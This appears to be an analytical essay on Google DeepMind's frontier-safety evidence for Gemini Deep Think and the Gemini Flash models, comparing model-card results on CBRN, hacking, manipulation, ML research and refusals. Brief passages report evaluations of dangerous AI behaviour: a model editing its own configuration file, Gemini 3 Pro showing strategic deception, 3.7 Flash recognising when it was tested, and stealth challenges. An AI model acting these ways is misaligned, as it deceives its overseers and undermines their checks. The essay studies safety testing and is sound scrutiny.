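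Mowshowitz replied that Google would have needed more tests either way. If Deep Think was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with similar software before releasing it, and if Deep Think was better, it needed its own tests. Mowshowitz added that convenience matters, because much of the difficulty in misusing a model is working out how to spend $1,000 effectively on one question.

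The upgrade ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had not yet announced, and not on Gemini 3 Pro, as Brown and Mowshowitz assumed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* page confirms that the later mode uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. This weakens Google's position, since subscribers got a new underlying model as well as more computation.

Brown's argument fits the December release better, because that version did run on Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq's software had already raised ordinary Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score above Deep Think's, which supports the claim that outsiders could match Deep Think. But the argument justifies releasing Deep Think without new tests only if Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro with a lot of computation in every domain. Google had done so for hacking, but not in the CBRN multiple-choice tests.

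Google later moved towards Brown's view. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, added "inference compute", the computation a model uses while answering, to the resources that Google seeks to give models during safety tests. The same update narrowed the rule on retesting. A material increase in performance now requires retesting only if Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

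### What the February tests found

Google published safety results for Deep Think mode on 19 February, a week after the upgrade. The results, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), come from a full evaluation that focused on the mode. The table compares them with the two earlier assessments. Google published no figures for the December version of Deep Think, which came between the assessments in the last two columns.

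| Test | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Alert threshold reached, under the old definition | Below alert threshold | Below alert threshold |
| Cyber | Alert threshold reached | Alert threshold reached | Below CCL, no more capable than without the mode |
| Manipulation, highest odds ratio | Not tested | 3.6 | 3.6 |
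| RE-Bench, average (human solution = 1) | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Situational awareness | 3 of 11 solved | 3 of 11 solved | Almost 100% success on three very hard challenges, no total given |
| Stealth | 1 of 4 solved | 1 of 4 solved | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |

The cybersecurity result is the most informative about Deep Think itself, because Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without the mode. After accounting for the cost of computation, Google DeepMind found that the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think. Even with a lot of computation, the model showed no sign of greater hacking ability in this mode.

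The mode was poor value, possibly because the same money buys many ordinary attempts. ARC Prize's costs imply that one Deep Think attempt on its puzzles costs as much as 95 ordinary ones. If that ratio held here and each ordinary attempt had a 3% chance of success, 95 independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of producing at least one success. A single Deep Think attempt would need a 94% chance of success to match that. The December version used the same general method, so it probably had no great advantage in hacking over ordinary Gemini 3 Pro either, but Google has published this comparison only for the newer model.

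The CBRN result is also mildly reassuring about the December release. Gemini 3.1 Pro was generally the stronger model, so if it stayed below the alert threshold in Deep Think mode, the earlier version probably did too. But the margin may have shrunk between the two assessments. Google called the information from Gemini 3 Pro "accurate and occasionally actionable", and that from Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode "highly accurate and actionable".

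The manipulation score did not change. The measure with the largest effect had an odds ratio of 3.6, meaning the odds of a change in belief were 3.6 times as high with the chatbot as with the flashcards. For example, if 20% of the flashcard group had changed their minds, about 47% of the chatbot group would have done so.

Performance rose clearly on machine learning research. In one task, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, half the 94 seconds that the human reference solution took. Google did not publish a RE-Bench score for Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from Deep Think and how much from the newer model. They also cannot tell whether the December version of Deep Think scored close to Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04 or well above it.

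The same problem affects the situational awareness results, where the change was largest. Google DeepMind reported almost perfect success on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently. One required the model to edit its own configuration file to write a longer answer. If Google's comparison included the December version, that version had not solved these challenges reliably. Google still placed the newer model below the alert threshold because it was inconsistent on the other challenges and no better at stealth. But in November, Google had cited weak situational awareness as one of two reasons why Gemini 3 Pro's deceptive tendencies were unlikely to cause severe harm, and by February that reason was weaker for Deep Think mode.

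## What safety evidence did Google publish for Flash?

Google published content-safety results for Gemini 3 Flash, but no tests of the model for severe risks such as cyberattacks. In the December 2025 model card, Google DeepMind argued that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro were enough because Flash was less capable. The argument is fairly strong for most risks in the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). It is weakest for cyberattacks, where Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold.

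### What Google described only for Gemini 3 Pro

The Flash card is five pages long. Google referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's architecture, training data, known limitations, safety policies, and risks and mitigations.

In that card, Google DeepMind listed public web documents, code, images, audio and video as training data, along with licensed material, data from users of Google's products and AI-generated text. The safety policies cover six kinds of content: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. Google's mitigations included filtering the training data, training the model on human feedback and adding safety filters to its products.

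The policies probably apply to every Gemini model, so a reference is enough for them, but it is less useful for limitations and risks. Google described Gemini 3 Pro as harder to jailbreak than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a Flash user can't learn from this how 3 Flash compares with 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) had been more specific. It listed weaknesses in causal understanding, complex logical deduction and counterfactual reasoning, and warned that the model could sound "preachy".

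Google's safety results for 3 Flash also don't show how often it invents an answer. The Gemini 3 Pro card mentions hallucinations only as a general limitation of such models and gives no rate. The omission matters more for Flash than for Pro because Flash became the free default in the Gemini app. Anyone who wanted a figure had to use outside tests, such as Artificial Analysis's.

### Content-safety results

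Google did report separate content-safety results for Flash, from five automated tests. The table shows them next to those for Gemini 3 Pro, all as percentage-point changes from the older model.

| Automated test | Which direction is better | Gemini 3 Flash vs. 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | Lower | -3.1 | -10.4 |
| Multilingual safety | Lower | +0.1 | +0.2 |
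| Image-to-text safety | Lower | -2.3 | +3.1 |
| Tone of refusals | Higher | +3.8 | +7.9 |
| Unjustified refusals | Lower | -10.4 | +3.7 |

In the 2.5 Flash card, Google DeepMind explained that a decrease on a safety test means fewer violations of its policies, so -3.1 is an improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) marks the refusal test "Lower is better", which means that the fall of 10.4 points is also an improvement, with 3 Flash wrongly refusing fewer prompts than 2.5 Flash. Google's description of the refusal test is confusing because it says the test measures the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", which would make a higher score better.

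On this reading, the results are good. Flash produced fewer violations on text and images while also refusing less, so the improvement did not come from making the model refuse more, which is an easy way to reduce violations. The multilingual result worsened by only 0.1 points, and Google's reviewers found that nearly all losses were false alarms or minor.

The main problem is that Google published no base rates. A drop of 3.1 points would have removed more than three quarters of the violations if 2.5 Flash had broken the rules on 4% of the text prompts, but only about 8% of them if it had broken the rules on 40%. Readers cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth, or how often Flash produces harmful content in ordinary use.

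The older model, 2.5 Flash, was also not a very demanding baseline, since its violation rates at release were 8.7 points higher than those of 2.0 Flash on text and 12.9 points higher on images. Google said the actual violations were minor and mostly involved requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative writing. The improvements in 3 Flash are smaller than those earlier increases, but Google revised its tests in between and warns against comparing figures across model cards, so it is unclear whether 3 Flash was better or worse than 2.0 Flash.

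Human testers also tried to provoke harmful answers from Flash. They were specialists from outside the model's development team but, according to the later 3.6 Flash card, within Google's own Trust & Safety organisation. They found Flash similar to or better than 2.5 Flash on content safety, and had no "egregious concerns" about problems beyond the formal policies. Flash also met Google's child-safety requirements for launch. In Flash's model card, Google DeepMind did not publish those requirements or say how many people tested the model or for how long. It reported no testing of Flash by outside groups.

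### The argument from Gemini 3 Pro's results

For severe risks, Google's argument has four steps:

1. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached no critical capability level (CCL).
2. Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro.
3. Flash is therefore unlikely to reach a CCL, and Google can rely on Pro's results.
4. Under the FSF, a model that reaches no CCL poses an acceptable level of severe risk, so Google could release Flash.

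In version 3 of the framework, Google DeepMind stated that it need not repeat an assessment if an earlier one is still appropriate. It had used almost the same wording in June 2025 to justify relying on tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro for 2.5 Flash.

Outside tests found Flash only slightly less capable than Pro overall. But Pro was far enough below the CCLs in machine learning research and manipulation that Flash could have been somewhat better than Pro in both areas and still have stayed below them.

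The evidence on CBRN weapons is less direct. Google DeepMind ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then ran limited checks on the final version. It also considered preliminary results from a Panoplia Laboratories trial, which examined whether AI models helped novices with biological laboratory work more than internet access alone. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro but no Gemini 3 model. Google's conclusion about Flash therefore depended partly on assumptions about how the three Gemini models compare. Still, Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the CBRN alert threshold, and Flash scored slightly lower than Pro on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

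Flash was "less capable" than Pro in general, but not clearly so in the abilities that matter most for cybersecurity. Flash scored higher than Pro in Google's own figures for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task step by step with tools. Google's hacking tests require similar skills, because the model has to run commands, write scripts and search the web.

Gemini 3 Pro was also above Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind described its strategy as a "safety buffer". If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the CCL. Because Gemini 3 Pro was above the threshold, that assumption did not cover Flash's hacking ability. In February 2026, Google gave Gemini 3 Pro's result as its reason for extra cyber tests of Gemini 3.1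 Pro. The same reason applied to Flash in December, but the Flash card reports no such tests.

Flash's low price also matters, because Google uses its hacking tests to estimate how much a model would cut an attacker's costs. Flash's tokens cost a quarter as much as Pro's, so even if Flash used twice as many per attempt, an attacker could afford twice as many attempts for the same money. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 53% with 75 attempts and 78% with 150. A slightly weaker model could therefore be more useful to an attacker with the same budget, though extra attempts would not help with an attack it cannot complete at all.

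None of this is evidence that Flash was dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 simulated attacks in Google's harder set, and Flash's lead over Pro of about two points on a coding benchmark is unlikely to have been enough to make it dangerous. Google could have settled the question by running the same hacking challenges on Flash and publishing its scores next to Pro's, for an equal number of attempts and an equal budget. It already had the challenges and would not have needed to repeat its expensive studies with human participants.

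Later tests support Google's conclusion. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is based on 3 Flash, scored 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 58.0% for 3 Flash. Google DeepMind tested the newer model's hacking ability and found it below the cyber CCL, so 3 Flash was very probably below it too, unless Google had made that CCL harder to reach in the meantime.

The argument also leaves out how Flash tends to behave. A less capable model can still deceive or manipulate people more often than a stronger one. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in some circumstances, but Google published no comparable result for Flash. The content-safety table gives some reason not to assume that the two behave alike, since Flash improved on its predecessor on images and unjustified refusals, while Pro did worse than its predecessor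 on both.

### How later Flash cards used the same approach

Google kept referring readers to earlier cards as it released new Flash models. To find a description of Gemini 3.8 Flash's training data, a reader has to go from its card through those for 3.7, 3.6, 3.5 and 3 Flash to the Gemini 3 Pro card, whose description Google wrote in November 2025. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as March 2026, so some of the model's training data did not exist when Google wrote the description.

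Google tested less consistently for severe risks. Of the models in this table, only 3.7 Flash had its own full evaluation.

| Model | Date of card | Main basis for Google's conclusion | Severe-risk tests reported for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber |
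| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own evaluation | All areas |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | None specified |

With 3.5 Flash, Google stopped arguing that the model was less capable. It acknowledged that 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding", but said its assessments had found no material increase over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the abilities that matter for severe risks. This argument is better than the one for 3 Flash because it concerns the relevant abilities instead of general ones. But apart from the outcome of the cyber tests, Google did not publish results that would let outsiders check it. Even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google published only a summary of its evaluation, and Mowshowitz complained that "we don't get details".

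The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro was harder to defend for 3.6 Flash. In Google DeepMind's own results, 3.6 Flash scored 49% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12%. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% and 3.1 Pro scored 42.6%. Google still reported no material increase in any area of the Frontier Safety Framework, including machine learning research. Both results can be true, since the benchmarks measure only some of the skills involved, but Google should have published an explanation given such large gains.

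Google released 3.7 Flash three weeks after 3.6 Flash, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*. This time it published results from a full evaluation under the April 2026 version of the FSF. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached no CCL and none of the "tracked" capability levels that the new version also includes, but that it did reach the alert thresholds for cyber and CBRN risks. In the CBRN tests, some experts got accurate and usable information from the model for every stage of two harmful scenarios. Google judged that the model was still below the CCL because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards some of the details.

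The CBRN result shows that Google can miss a warning sign when it relies on tests of another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the CBRN alert threshold in February, so its results would not have indicated that 3.7 Flash would reach it. Google has not said whether 3.5 or 3.6 Flash would also have reached the threshold. The change in the framework may explain part of the difference between 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash.

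The evaluation also found that 3.7 Flash was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at situational awareness. It could recognise when it was being tested but could not get around the test's restrictions. Google released the model with updated safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse. Google DeepMind first promised a fuller report "shortly" and later added a link to one.

For 3.8 Flash, Google went back to relying on a comparison with an earlier model. Google DeepMind wrote that its assessments had found no material increase over 3.7 Flash in the areas that the FSF covers. But 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for both CBRN risks and cyberattacks, which left no safety buffer in either area. Google had responded to the cyber alert for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash with additional tests, but the 3.8 Flash card mentions none for either risk.
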